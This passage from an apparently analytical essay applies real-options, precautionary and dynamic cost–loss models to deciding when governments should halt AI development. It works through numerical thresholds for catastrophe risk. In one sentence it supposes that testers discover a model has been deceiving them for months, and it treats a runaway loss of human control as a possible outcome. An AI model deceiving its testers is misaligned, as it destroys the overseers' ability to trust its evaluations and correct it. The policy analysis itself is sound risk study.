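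The contradiction comes from treating one act as a commitment and its alternative as doing nothing. Whichever act economists call the investment, the launch or the restriction, they assume that the world can always do it later. They cannot use the threshold formula to determine for which act that assumption is right.

### The case against early AI bills

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats restriction as the investment that can be delayed. He argues that a widening gap between technology and the law, a common complaint, can be a good reason to wait, because regulators hold a "regulatory real option" and can keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. He adds that the United States already has rules in the meantime, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents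 relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

For many harms, there is a good argument for waiting for evidence before legislating. If a hiring program discriminates, a court can award damages, the company can change the program, and lawmakers can learn from the case what a statute should cover. Suppose that a law would cause a permanent loss of 10 in innovation, that there is a 10 percent chance it will prove necessary, and that a year's wait will settle whether it is. Passing the law now has a 90 percent chance of causing that loss needlessly, so waiting saves 9 on average. If the harm during the year would cost 50 to repair, and occurs only if the law is necessary, the expected harm from waiting is 5, which is less than the 9 saved, so waiting is better.

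Most of the tools on Rinehart's list work after someone has been hurt. They can't compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control, and a company can't recall a model that other people have already copied. Suppose the possible harm is a catastrophe of 1,000 instead of a repairable 50 and, if the law is necessary, there is a 20 percent chance of passing the point of no return during the year. The expected loss is then about 20, so the law should not wait.

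Rinehart briefly addresses such cases. He writes that "if we're worried about existential risks, detection is more important than prevention", and that the federal government, rather than the states, should deal with speculative risks. But he doesn't explain why detection should matter more. Detection helps only if it comes in time, so a government that relied on it would need early-warning instruments and the power to stop a developer at short notice. That power may require the kind of law he wants to postpone.

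The argument also depends on early legislation being hard to reverse, which Rinehart doesn't show. A legislature can amend or repeal a law, or give it an expiry date. Only some of the law's costs would be permanent, such as money companies had spent on compliance or products they had abandoned. Waiting has costs for business too. Rinehart acknowledges that a regulator's freedom to act later creates legal uncertainty for companies. By Bernanke's reasoning, this uncertainty could make them postpone investments. In his example, firms don't know whether a new energy cartel will last, so they put off buying both energy-saving and energy-intensive machinery until they find out.

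### Where the mathematics fits AI badly

The threshold formula comes from the pricing of financial options. A trader can often reproduce an option's payoff by holding the right mix of shares and debt, and the cost of that mix determines the option's price regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. The method also works for a copper mine, because its value follows the price of copper. No traded asset follows the danger of losing control of AI. Shares in AI companies reflect profits, and there might be nobody left to collect on a bet that a catastrophe would happen. An analyst therefore has to choose the discount rate by judgement, and reasonable people differ widely over how much to discount the distant future. With volatility at 20 percent, the multiple is about 3.7 if the interest and payout rates are both 1 percent, and about 1.6 if both are 8 percent.

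Volatility is also hard to estimate. For copper, it can be estimated from decades of prices, but there is no comparable record of the net value of frontier AI. The formula also assumes that value moves in small steps with constant volatility, so that an investor can watch it approach the threshold. But the expected value of launching a model could collapse within hours if testers found that it had been deceiving them for months.

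The formula also leaves out losses that prevent any further decisions. In the factory example, a firm that waits forgoes a year's revenue, and a firm that builds too early loses money but can go on to other projects. The standard model assumes that the opportunity to invest lasts forever, though an economist can partly relax this assumption. If there is a 4 percent chance each year that the opportunity to restrict AI will disappear, the multiple in the standard example drops from 2 to about 1.6. But that adjustment counts only the lost opportunity, as if a rival had bought the factory site, and leaves out the harm from the catastrophe itself.

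## When halting and continuing can both be irreversible

Climate economists were already working on a version of this problem in the 1990s. A power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. If it waits for better evidence, the carbon dioxide it emits in the meantime will stay in the air for about a century, whatever the evidence shows. Both choices are partly irreversible, so a general warning against irreversible choices does not help the company decide.

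### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed these two irreversibilities against each other. Someone who expects to learn more about the climate might emit less today, in case the damage proves serious and permanent, but might also invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves a waste. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises Kolstad's model results. If the pollution is permanent and society can recover the full cost of controlling it, faster learning is a reason to emit less now. If part of that cost is unrecoverable, faster learning can be a reason to emit either more or less.

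Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, studied a simpler case that leaves out unrecoverable spending on equipment and keeps only the lasting pollution, which society cannot undo by emitting a negative amount. They found that the prospect of learning need not call for lower emissions, even though pollution is the only irreversibility in the model, for reasons explained below.

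In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), Robert Pindyck considers a policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the pollutant decays annually. In ten years, people will learn whether the yearly damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. The damage prevented has an expected present value of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would favor adopting the policy at once. Yet waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that society will never have to spend the $2 billion.

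Pindyck then varied the assumptions. In the table, the cost of acting now is the expected policy savings that society gives up by not waiting, and the benefit is the damage that only immediate action prevents.

| Case | Cost of acting now ($ billion) | Benefit of acting now ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1 percent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
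| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Society can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

When the pollutant decays more slowly, its damage is less reversible and acting now becomes the better choice. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility, because a pollutant that lingers also does more damage in total, $3 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and the decay rate enters Pindyck's formula only through that total. If each ton did a sixth less damage a year, the total would return to $2.5 billion and waiting would again be better by $87 million, despite the slower decay. In this example, the case for early action comes from the amount of irreversible harm done during the wait.

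The last row is the closest parallel to a halt to AI development. With the original numbers it is better to wait, but if society could recover more than about 75 percent of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years, it should adopt the policy today. The pollution is the same in both cases, but a precaution is worth taking earlier when people can reverse it.

In Pindyck's 1998 paper, society can adopt the policy at any time, and the damage per ton fluctuates forever instead of settling after ten years. With the same cost and emissions, and damage that varies by about 20 percent a year, society should adopt the policy only when the damage reaches $32 a ton, compared with $16 if there were no uncertainty. Throughout the paper, the irreversibility of the policy outweighs that of emissions, so more uncertainty always means more delay. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits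 society to lower emissions for all future years, while waiting a short time adds only the emissions from that period. He also concedes that treating the whole cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

*Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck, 2011) reported a subtle error in both papers' exact solutions and replaced them with numerical ones. The figures in the table don't depend on the faulty solutions. The $32 threshold comes from the case in which damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, and *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* gives a complete proof of the solution for that case. However, Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that whether uncertainty favours delay depends on its type and level.

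Pindyck's explanation for delay is reasonable for carbon dioxide, since one more year of emissions adds only a little to what has built up over two centuries. It may not be reasonable for AI, because if a takeoff is under way, the whole catastrophe could happen during a short period of further development. Pindyck mentions models in which pollution can trigger a sudden disaster that permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero, but he thinks such a risk has a very limited effect, equivalent to a higher discount rate. In the AI example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the gain from successful development, so the calculation needs a separate term for the probability of catastrophe during the wait.

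### The break-even chance of catastrophe

The first form of the AI example, with a runaway probability of 0.1 and payoffs of +100 for success, −1,000 for catastrophe and 0 for stopping, made halting permanent and one more period of development harmless. Three probabilities can replace those assumptions:

- h is the chance, if the state is runaway, that catastrophe happens or becomes unavoidable before the next decision.
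- r is the chance that a halt becomes permanent, whatever people learn.
- q is the chance that people learn the true state during a halt.

(Here r is no longer an interest rate, and q is no longer the chance that a halt works.) Suppose also that a one-period delay lowers the payoff by 5 in the benign state, because some benefits arrive later. As before, a government that continues will know the state by the next decision, unless catastrophe comes first.

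If the government continues, it gains 100 in the benign state. In the runaway state it loses 1,000 with probability h, and otherwise stops in time and gets 0. Continuing is therefore worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × h × 1,000 = 90 − 100h.

If the government halts, it gains something only if the state is benign, the evidence shows this, and the halt can still end. It then gets 95, the original 100 minus the cost of delay. If the three conditions are independent, halting is worth

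0.9 × q × (1 − r) × 95 = 85.5q(1 − r).

In every other case the result is 0. In particular, a government that has learned nothing by the end of the halt should not permanently resume development, because doing so would be worth 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −14.5.

Halting is better when 85.5q(1 − r) is greater than 90 − 100h, which means when

h > 0.9 − 0.855q(1 − r).

The table gives this break-even value of h for several kinds of halt. The last column repeats the calculation for a catastrophe valued at −10,000 instead of −1,000. Continuing is then worth 90 − 1,000h, and halting is better when h > 0.09 − 0.0855q(1 − r).

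| Chance of learning during a halt (q) | Chance that the halt becomes permanent (r) | Value of halting | Break-even h, catastrophe of −1,000 | Break-even h, catastrophe of −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.5 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42.8 | 47% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 0, or any value if r = 1 | any value, or 1 | 0 | 90% | 9% |

If people are sure to learn the truth during a halt and sure to be able to lift it, they should halt even if a runaway state has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing catastrophe in the next period. If the halt has an even chance of becoming permanent, the danger has to be about ten times as great to justify halting. So two people can agree entirely about AI and still disagree about halting, because only one of them expects governments to lift a halt if the danger proves unreal.

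When h is zero, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, as the bad-news principle implies. When h is above zero, making the catastrophe ten times as bad reduces every break-even value to a tenth. If h is 5 percent and a halt has an even chance of becoming permanent, a government that values the catastrophe at −1,000 should continue, because continuing is worth 85 and halting about 43. A government that values it at −10,000 should halt, because continuing is then worth only 40.

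The general formula makes it easy to try other numbers. If p is the probability of the runaway state, G the gain from continuing in the benign state, d the cost of delay and L the loss from catastrophe, halting is better when

h > (1 − p) × [G − (G − d)q(1 − r)] / (pL).

With the payoffs used here, the formula holds for p above about 9 percent. Below that, a government that had learned nothing would resume development anyway. If a halt has an even chance of becoming permanent and people are certain to learn the state during it, raising p from 10 to 20 percent reduces the break-even value from 47 to 21 percent.

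Two of the assumptions make halting look worse than it may be. One is that learning nothing and never lifting the halt are independent. They could easily occur together, since a halt is most likely to drag on when nobody can show that ending it is safe. If each has a one-half chance and they always coincide, the halt succeeds half the time instead of a quarter, and the break-even value falls from 69 percent to 47 percent.

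The other assumption is that the second decision is final. A government that learned nothing during a halt might restart development for one period and learn from that, as it could have done at the outset. Suppose the government can certainly lift the halt and has an even chance of learning the state during it. Halting is then worth 85.5 − 50h, because the government risks further development only if it learned nothing during the halt. The break-even value drops from 47 percent to 9 percent. The option to restart doesn't help a government that can't lift its halt, so whether a halt can end matters more than whether people will learn much during it. Similarly, Pindyck reports that Kolstad, using a 1994 climate policy model, found temporary emissions cuts better than permanent ones.

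### Quasi-option value on both sides

In the first form of the example, only continuing had quasi-option value, because a permanent halt left no later decision for information to improve. Now suppose that h = 1, q = 1 and r = 0. In the runaway state, continuing is then certain to cause catastrophe before the next decision, while a halt is sure to reveal the state and governments can lift the halt freely. Continuing is worth −10 with or without the information, which arrives too late to prevent the catastrophe. Halting is worth 0 to a government that expects to learn nothing, because it would never resume development, and 85.5 to one that expects to learn the state. Halting therefore has all of the quasi-option value, 85.5.

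This is the purest form of the mirror argument for halting, in which continuing corresponds to building on the forest and halting to leaving it standing. Two people can both apply Arrow and Fisher's theory correctly, one to argue for halting and the other for continuing, if they assume different values of h and r.

Between these extremes, both choices have quasi-option value. If h is 50 percent, continuing is worth 40 to a government that will know the state at the next decision. Without that knowledge, its best plan after the first period would be to carry on, which is worth −10. So the quasi-option value of continuing is 50. For a halt with q = 1 and r = 0, it stays at 85.5 whatever h is:

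| h | Value of continuing | Quasi-option value of continuing | Value of halting | Quasi-option value of halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| 100% | −10 | 0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |

At 10 percent, continuing has the larger quasi-option value, but halting is still better by 5.5, because quasi-option value leaves out the harm the first step does.

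### Why learning does not always favour the reversible choice

Expecting to learn more later tends to favour keeping options open, which economists call the *irreversibility effect*. The effect is reliable in an all-or-nothing choice like Arrow and Fisher's, but it can fail in choices of degree, such as how much development to allow.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general test. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate it for a choice between different amounts of a possibly harmful activity. Let c be the amount that people allow now, such as tons of carbon dioxide or the size of the largest permitted training run. Let π be the probabilities that they will assign to the possible states of the world after the new evidence comes in, and let J(c, π) be the best expected value they can then obtain. The derivative ∂J/∂c is the effect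 on that later value of allowing slightly more today. Epstein's condition is that

- better information lowers the best c if ∂J/∂c is concave in π, and
- better information raises the best c if ∂J/∂c is convex in π.

A function is concave if its value at the average of any two points is at least the average of its values at those points, and convex if it is at most that average. Better information spreads out the beliefs people may later hold without changing their average, so the function's curvature determines whether that spread makes today's activity look better or worse.

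For example, suppose a government now gives the runaway state a probability of 10 percent, and evidence next year will move this to 0 or 20 percent with equal probability. Suppose also that a slightly higher ceiling on training runs would be worth 10 in later years if the probability fell to 0, 4 if it stayed at 10 percent, and −6 if it rose to 20 percent. Without the evidence, the higher ceiling is worth 4. With the evidence, it is worth 2 on average, the mean of 10 and −6, so the prospect of learning is a reason for a lower ceiling. But if the government could fully undo the effects of the higher ceiling after the probability rose to 20 percent, the −6 might be 0 instead. The average would then be 5, and the prospect of learning would be a reason for a higher ceiling.

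These numbers are only an illustration. The sign of a partial halt's quasi-option value depends on how much harm today's extra development would do if next year's news were bad, and how much good it would do if the news were good, so knowing that development is irreversible is not enough to determine it.

In many problems, ∂J/∂c is neither concave nor convex, and the answer varies with the kind of evidence people expect. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions. In older models of irreversibility, today's choice affects the future only by removing options, but in a warming model, past emissions also do harm directly. People who expect to learn can plan to cut emissions sharply if the news is bad, and that plan makes a ton emitted today less dangerous. As Gollier and colleagues describe the result, the prospect of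 learning can be a reason to emit more now, even though nobody can remove the gas later.

The Ulphs' theoretical result is only that the hope of better information doesn't by itself justify lower emissions. People may still have good reasons to cut emissions at once, such as the damage they already expect. Times Higher Education overstated the result when it reported the Ulphs' work as a claim that cutting emissions would be economically damaging and that increasing them might even be beneficial.

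Later work has clarified when the irreversibility effect holds. Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that the effect of information is ambiguous in general, and identify every form of their model in which it has a definite direction. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argue more optimistically that Epstein's theorem applies more widely than earlier authors believed, including to problems where the benefits in one period depend on actions in another. Accumulating pollution is such a problem, and so is AI research in which each model helps to build the next.

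### The precautionary principle

People who want to halt AI development sometimes appeal to the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The cost–loss rule already includes a modest reading of this principle, since the rule's threshold for acting may be far below certainty.

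Gollier and colleagues gave the principle a more demanding interpretation. They imagined two societies that face the same risk from a useful but possibly toxic product. Scientists will learn more about the damage in one society, while no new information will ever arrive in the other. On this view, the principle has economic support if the society that expects to learn should take at least as much care today as the one that does not.

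In their model, people consume an amount c₁ of the product now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the early consumption remains toxic, and x is the unknown damage per unit of the accumulated total. Between the two periods, people see a scientific finding y. They choose c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E{max E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y]},

where the inner maximum is over c₂, and u and v measure how much people value what they have in each period. So people choose c₁ before seeing the finding and c₂ after it.

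Expecting to learn more about a danger has two opposite effects on how much people hold back now. They will be able to adjust their consumption to the true danger later, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect. But people who respond to the evidence will also take more risk after good news and less after bad news. This makes their future more uncertain today, which gives a cautious person a reason to hold back, much as uncertain wages are a reason to save.

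The balance depends on two properties of v. *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures dislike of risk. *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more someone saves when their future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that better information calls for less consumption now only if

P ≥ 2A,

that is, only if prudence is at least twice as large as risk aversion. The condition is also sufficient in some cases, for instance if the risk is small or the damage has only two possible values.

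Economists often assume that people's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth is a constant, γ. If w is wealth, A is then γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Learning is a reason for more care today when γ is 0.5, because P is 1.5/w and 2A is only 1/w, but a reason for less care when γ is 2, because P is 3/w and 2A is 4/w. When γ is 1, learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues point out that many climate models use this value, which may explain why Nordhaus and others found that learning hardly affected the best policy.

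In their numerical example, the damage per unit is either 0.8 or 1.15, and the most informative research shifts the probability of the higher value from 50 percent to either 30 or 70 percent. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this research lowers the best early consumption from 10 to 4. If the toxic product also can't be removed faster than it decays, the best early consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2 and the same restriction, the two effects conflict, and better research can raise or lower early consumption depending on how informative the research already is.

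Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high average return on shares requires a value of about 30. If γ is that high, expected learning is a reason for less care today, at least when the accumulation is fully reversible. The economic case for this version of the precautionary principle is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests, though Gollier and colleagues consider their conditions both restrictive and plausible.

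In the AI example, the choice is all or nothing and the government compares simple averages, so the condition P ≥ 2A does not apply. The condition is more relevant to a government that sets a ceiling on training runs and adjusts it each year. Even then, the model fits only loosely, because Gollier and colleagues assume that damage is proportional to accumulated consumption, while the danger from AI might stay low up to some level of capability and then rise suddenly.

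Their model also has no equivalent of a halt that becomes permanent. Only the accumulation of the toxic product is irreversible, and people can always consume more later if the research is reassuring. Gollier and colleagues note that a different restriction, limiting later consumption to a multiple of earlier consumption, could probably have reversed the case for precaution. Kolstad used a restriction of this kind, requiring society to control at least as much pollution later as it had earlier, and early precaution was no longer the best policy. An advocate of halting who relies on the precautionary principle therefore also needs to show that governments could and would lift the halt if the danger proved unreal.

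## Cost–loss decisions repeated over time

In the break-even calculations above, the government had one more decision after the first, but a real government could decide again every month as new evidence came in. Users of weather forecasts are often in this position, because they can act on today's forecast or wait for tomorrow's. A *dynamic cost–loss model* repeats the cost–loss decision over several periods, with new forecasts and changing costs of protection. Solving one means working backwards from the last period, when waiting is no longer possible and the single-decision rule applies.

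### Protecting a crop for a season

Murphy, Katz, Winkler and Hsu (1985), in *Repetitive Decision Making and the Value of Forecasts in the Cost–Loss Ratio Situation*, studied a decision-maker who must choose again and again whether to pay for protection. Think of a fruit grower who can heat an orchard on cold nights. Heating costs C a night. A frost on an unheated night destroys the crop, which is worth L, and the grower then has nothing left to protect. Let p be the chance of frost each night, and let Eₙ be the lowest expected expense when n nights remain. With no nights left, E₀ = 0. With n nights left,

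Eₙ = min{C + Eₙ₋₁, pL + (1 − p)Eₙ₋₁}.

The first expression is the expense if the grower heats the orchard tonight, and the second is the expense if the grower doesn't. Heating is better when

p > C/(L − Eₙ₋₁).

The single-decision threshold, C/L, is therefore correct only on the last night. On earlier nights the threshold is higher, because a crop that will be expensive to protect later is worth less now. Suppose heating costs 10 a night, the crop is worth 100 and the chance of frost each night is 20 percent. Under the single-decision rule, the grower would heat every night. But with seven nights left, including tonight, the grower expects to spend 60 on later nights, so saving the crop tonight is worth only 40. A 20 percent chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 8, less than the 10 that heating costs, so the grower should not heat tonight.

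The same reasoning applies to a halt that a government must keep paying for. If each month of halting costs 10, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and the government expects to spend 500 on later months, the monthly chance of catastrophe at which halting becomes worthwhile rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. The recursion can also handle a loss that ends all further decisions, which the single-decision rule ignores, because the grower has no later expenses after a frost.

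In *Analysing the economic value of meteorological information to improve crop risk management*, Cerdá and Quiroga (2015) found an exact solution to a version of the cost–loss problem with two seasons in one crop cycle. The solution agrees with earlier numerical results and divides the possible combinations of protection cost, avoided loss and forecast quality into several ranges, each with its own best policy.

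In the grower's problem here, one night's weather gives no information about the next, whereas an AI world that is in the runaway or benign state stays in it from month to month. *Dynamic Cost Loss Ratio Decision-Making Model with an Autocorrelated Climate Variable* (Katz 1993) allows adverse weather on one occasion to change the chance of adverse weather on the next. It shows that knowing about this link can be valuable even to someone who receives no forecasts. For AI, the corresponding information is that no catastrophe has happened yet, which is only weak evidence of the benign state. If a runaway state has a 5 percent chance of producing catastrophe each month, one quiet month lowers a 10 percent probability of that state only to about 9.5 percent.

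### Waiting for a better forecast of one event

Halting AI development now and halting it next month protect against the same catastrophe, whereas heating tonight and heating tomorrow protect against different frosts. *Optimal Decision Making and the Value of Information in a Time-Dependent Version of the Cost–Loss Ratio Situation* (Murphy and Ye, 1990) examines decisions about a single event, where forecasts improve as the event approaches but protection becomes more expensive or less effective.

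Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, give a simple version about an outdoor event planned for Saturday. Cancelling costs C₂ on Thursday and a larger amount, C₁, on Friday. Going ahead in bad weather costs L, which is larger still. On Friday, the organiser can use the single-decision rule and cancel if the chance of bad weather exceeds C₁/L. On Thursday, the organiser needs to know two things about Friday: the chance a that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make them cancel, and the chance b that the weather will turn out bad if they don't. Waiting then has an expected cost of

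aC₁ + (1 − a)bL,

and the organiser should cancel on Thursday only if C₂ is lower than this.

For example, suppose that cancelling costs 100 on Thursday and 150 on Friday, and that bad weather would cost 1,000. Friday's forecast has a 30 percent chance of leading the organiser to cancel. The chance of bad weather averages 60 percent if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. On Thursday, the overall chance of bad weather is 21.5 percent, more than double the 10 percent threshold for a single decision. Yet the organiser should wait, because waiting costs 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 80 on average, less than the 100 it costs to cancel on Thursday.

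Jewson and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on temperature forecasts. With synthetic data, it did at least as well as several simpler strategies in every case, and often better. With real forecasts, it was better overall, although the best of the simpler strategies beat it for some combinations of costs.

The formula also implies that the organiser should never cancel on Thursday if cancelling on Friday costs the same. This holds only because Saturday's bad weather can't ruin the event before the organiser decides on Friday.

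### Preparing for a hurricane

The date of a hurricane's arrival is less certain. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, studied people who must decide whether to prepare for an approaching storm, such as a naval commander who can order ships out of port. Their conference paper on the same problem, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replaces the choice "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait". The decision-maker chooses again every six hours, when a new forecast arrives, until they protect the target or the threat ends. They cannot undo the protection.

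Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, explains the calculation. The model divides the Atlantic into a grid and describes a storm by its position and, in one important region, its direction of travel. Let qⱼₖ be the probability that a storm in state j will be in state k six hours later. Regnier and Harr estimated these probabilities from the tracks of 538 storms between 1950 and 2002. Let τⱼ be the shortest time in which a storm in state j could reach the target, and C(τⱼ) the cost of preparing at that point. The lowest expected cost in state j is

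Vⱼ = min{C(τⱼ), Σₖ qⱼₖVₖ}.

The sum is the expected cost of waiting six hours and then making the best choice. V is 1, the full loss that preparation could have prevented, if the storm hits an unprepared target, and 0 if the storm dies out first. Preparing costs 0.1 while there is enough time to do it properly, and the cost then rises towards 1 as the storm gets closer.

For targets at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, Regnier and Harr compared this policy with applying the single-decision rule afresh every six hours. Anticipating later forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 6 percent at Norfolk and up to 8 percent at Galveston. The savings were largest for preparations that take between 24 and 60 hours, where waiting another 6 to 12 hours was often worthwhile. In 10,000 simulated storms, the policy reduced false alarms by about a quarter but slightly increased the number of late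 preparations and strikes on unprepared targets.

The savings are modest partly because the other policy could also respond to new forecasts. Its users reconsidered every six hours, but each time they chose as if they would never get another chance. The 8 percent therefore measures only the extra value of planning for later forecasts, not the value of being able to act later. Someone who compared halting now with never halting could make a much larger mistake.

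Decision-makers can also benefit from better forecasts by preparing faster. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, explains that people who need less time to prepare for a storm can decide later, with substantially better forecasts, which reduces the expected total cost of preparations and storm damage. Similarly, a government that could carry out a halt in a week instead of three months could wait longer for better evidence.

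### Halting before the evidence arrives

The hurricane recursion also applies to AI, with catastrophe in place of the strike. Suppose again that a halt costs 10 whenever it happens and a catastrophe costs 1,000. A perfect signal will reveal the state next month, but in the runaway state the catastrophe comes before the signal with probability f, the same quantity as h in the previous section.

Working backwards, a government that waits will halt next month only if the signal shows a runaway state. With p again the probability of that state, the expected cost of waiting has the form given earlier for evidence that may come too late:

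p × [10(1 − f) + 1,000f].

Halting now costs 10, so it is better when

p > 10/[10(1 − f) + 1,000f].

If f is zero, the denominator is 10 and the threshold is 100 percent, so halting now is never better than waiting. At f = 0.05, the denominator is 9.5 + 50 = 59.5 and the threshold is about 17 percent. At f = 0.2, the denominator is 8 + 200 = 208 and the threshold is about 5 percent. At f = 1, the denominator is 1,000 and the threshold is 1 percent, the same as in the single-decision rule, because the evidence always comes after the catastrophe, when it is useless.

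Even small values of f lower the threshold sharply because a catastrophe costs a hundred times as much as a halt. A 1 percent chance that the catastrophe comes first cuts the threshold from 100 to about 50 percent. The risk that a late halt fails has almost the same effect. If f is zero but a halt next month would have a 5 percent chance of failing, waiting costs 10 + 50 = 60 in the runaway state, and the threshold is again about 17 percent.

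Now suppose that the signal is imperfect. It misses one runaway state in ten and gives a false alarm in one benign state in ten. With f at 0.05, the cost of waiting in the runaway state has two parts:

- The catastrophe may come before the signal, which adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.
- Otherwise the government halts in nine cases out of ten and suffers the catastrophe in the tenth, which adds 0.95 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 103.6.

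The total is about 153.6. In the benign state, false alarms cost 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. Waiting therefore costs 153.6p + (1 − p), which equals 10 when p is 9/152.6, or about 6 percent.

| Chance that the catastrophe comes first (f) | Threshold with a perfect signal | Threshold with the imperfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 17% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
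| 100% | 1% | 1% |

In the top row, with the imperfect signal, halting now and waiting are equally good when the probability is above 8.3 percent. The signal misses one runaway in ten, so even an all-clear would leave the probability above 1 percent, and the government would halt next month whatever the signal showed. If f is above zero, waiting for such a signal is worse than halting now, because the government runs an extra risk and then halts anyway. A poor signal therefore limits the case for waiting even if a takeoff would be slow.

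Most of the fall from 17 to 6 percent comes from missed runaways. Eliminating false alarms would raise the threshold only to about 6.5 percent, while eliminating misses would raise it to about 15 percent. Since an unnecessary halt costs only 10, a government that plans to wait should prefer an alarm that goes off too easily. With a 1 percent miss rate and a 40 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold would be about 9 percent, compared with 6 percent for the more balanced signal.

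The government may also have to wait more than one month. Suppose the signal will be perfect, and f is 5 percent in each month until it arrives. One month before the signal, waiting has an expected cost of 59.5 in the runaway state. Two months before, it costs 50 for the first month's danger plus 0.95 × 59.5 for what follows, or about 106.5. Three months before, it costs 50 + 0.95 × 106.5, or about 151. The thresholds are 10 divided by each of these amounts:

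| Months until the signal | Threshold for halting now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 12 | 2.2% |

A government that puts the probability of a runaway state at 8 percent should wait if the signal is two months away, but halt now if it is three months away. It therefore needs a reliable estimate of when the signal will arrive. If the signal always seemed to be two months away, the government might keep postponing the halt, and after a year the chance that catastrophe had occurred would be 46 percent if the runaway state were real.

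### What carries over from weather to AI

These calculations need values for p, f and the signal's error rates. Regnier and Harr could estimate theirs from 538 storms, but nobody has records of an earlier takeoff. Regnier's *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* proposes publishing an "information forecast" of how good the weather forecast will be at each later time. In its simplest form, this is the average error of past forecasts made with the same lead time. Governments have no comparable record from which to estimate how much clearer the evidence of takeoff will be in six months.

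Jewson and colleagues can calculate how far the forecast for Saturday's weather is likely to move between Thursday and Friday. They assume that forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In their temperature example, the errors have a known spread, and Friday's error is unrelated to the size of the revision. If the standard deviation of the error is 3 degrees on Thursday and 2 on Friday, the standard deviation of the revision is √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 degrees. *Sequential Decision Problems*, which uses successive forecasts in a similar recursion, first checks actual forecasters' records to see whether their revisions follow the assumed pattern. No one can calibrate estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of outcomes to compare them with.

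One consequence of calibration does apply to AI, because it requires only consistent beliefs. The average of the probabilities someone may hold next month, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the probability they hold today. Someone who puts the probability of the runaway state at 2 percent can therefore expect at most a 2 percent chance of later becoming certain of it. If they expect later evidence to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it now.

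Storms also move at limited speeds. The hurricane model has about 11 million conceivable moves from one state to another, but only 9,445 have a probability above zero, because a storm rarely travels far in six hours. A commander can therefore calculate the earliest the storm could arrive and be sure that waiting is safe until then. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how far AI capability could advance in a month, so a government can't assume that f is zero just because nothing dangerous is close today.

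The reported savings in money and false alarms depend on repetition. A port that follows the policy for decades may save more on needless preparations than it loses from the occasional extra strike. A takeoff offers no such repetition, but the recursion still gives the action with the lower expected cost because it requires only probabilities and costs. People who reject expected value for a one-time choice about human survival will therefore also reject the thresholds.

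The recursion can include losses that are not survivable, but it needs a figure for them, which is easier to find for a damaged port than for the end of human control. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold at f = 0.05 with a perfect signal falls from 17 to about 2 percent. *Valuing Predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) offers a closer model for a ceiling on training runs that governments adjust each year. Its decision-maker receives new forecasts every period and can adapt to changing conditions at a cost. But that model, too, suits activities that can continue after a mistake.

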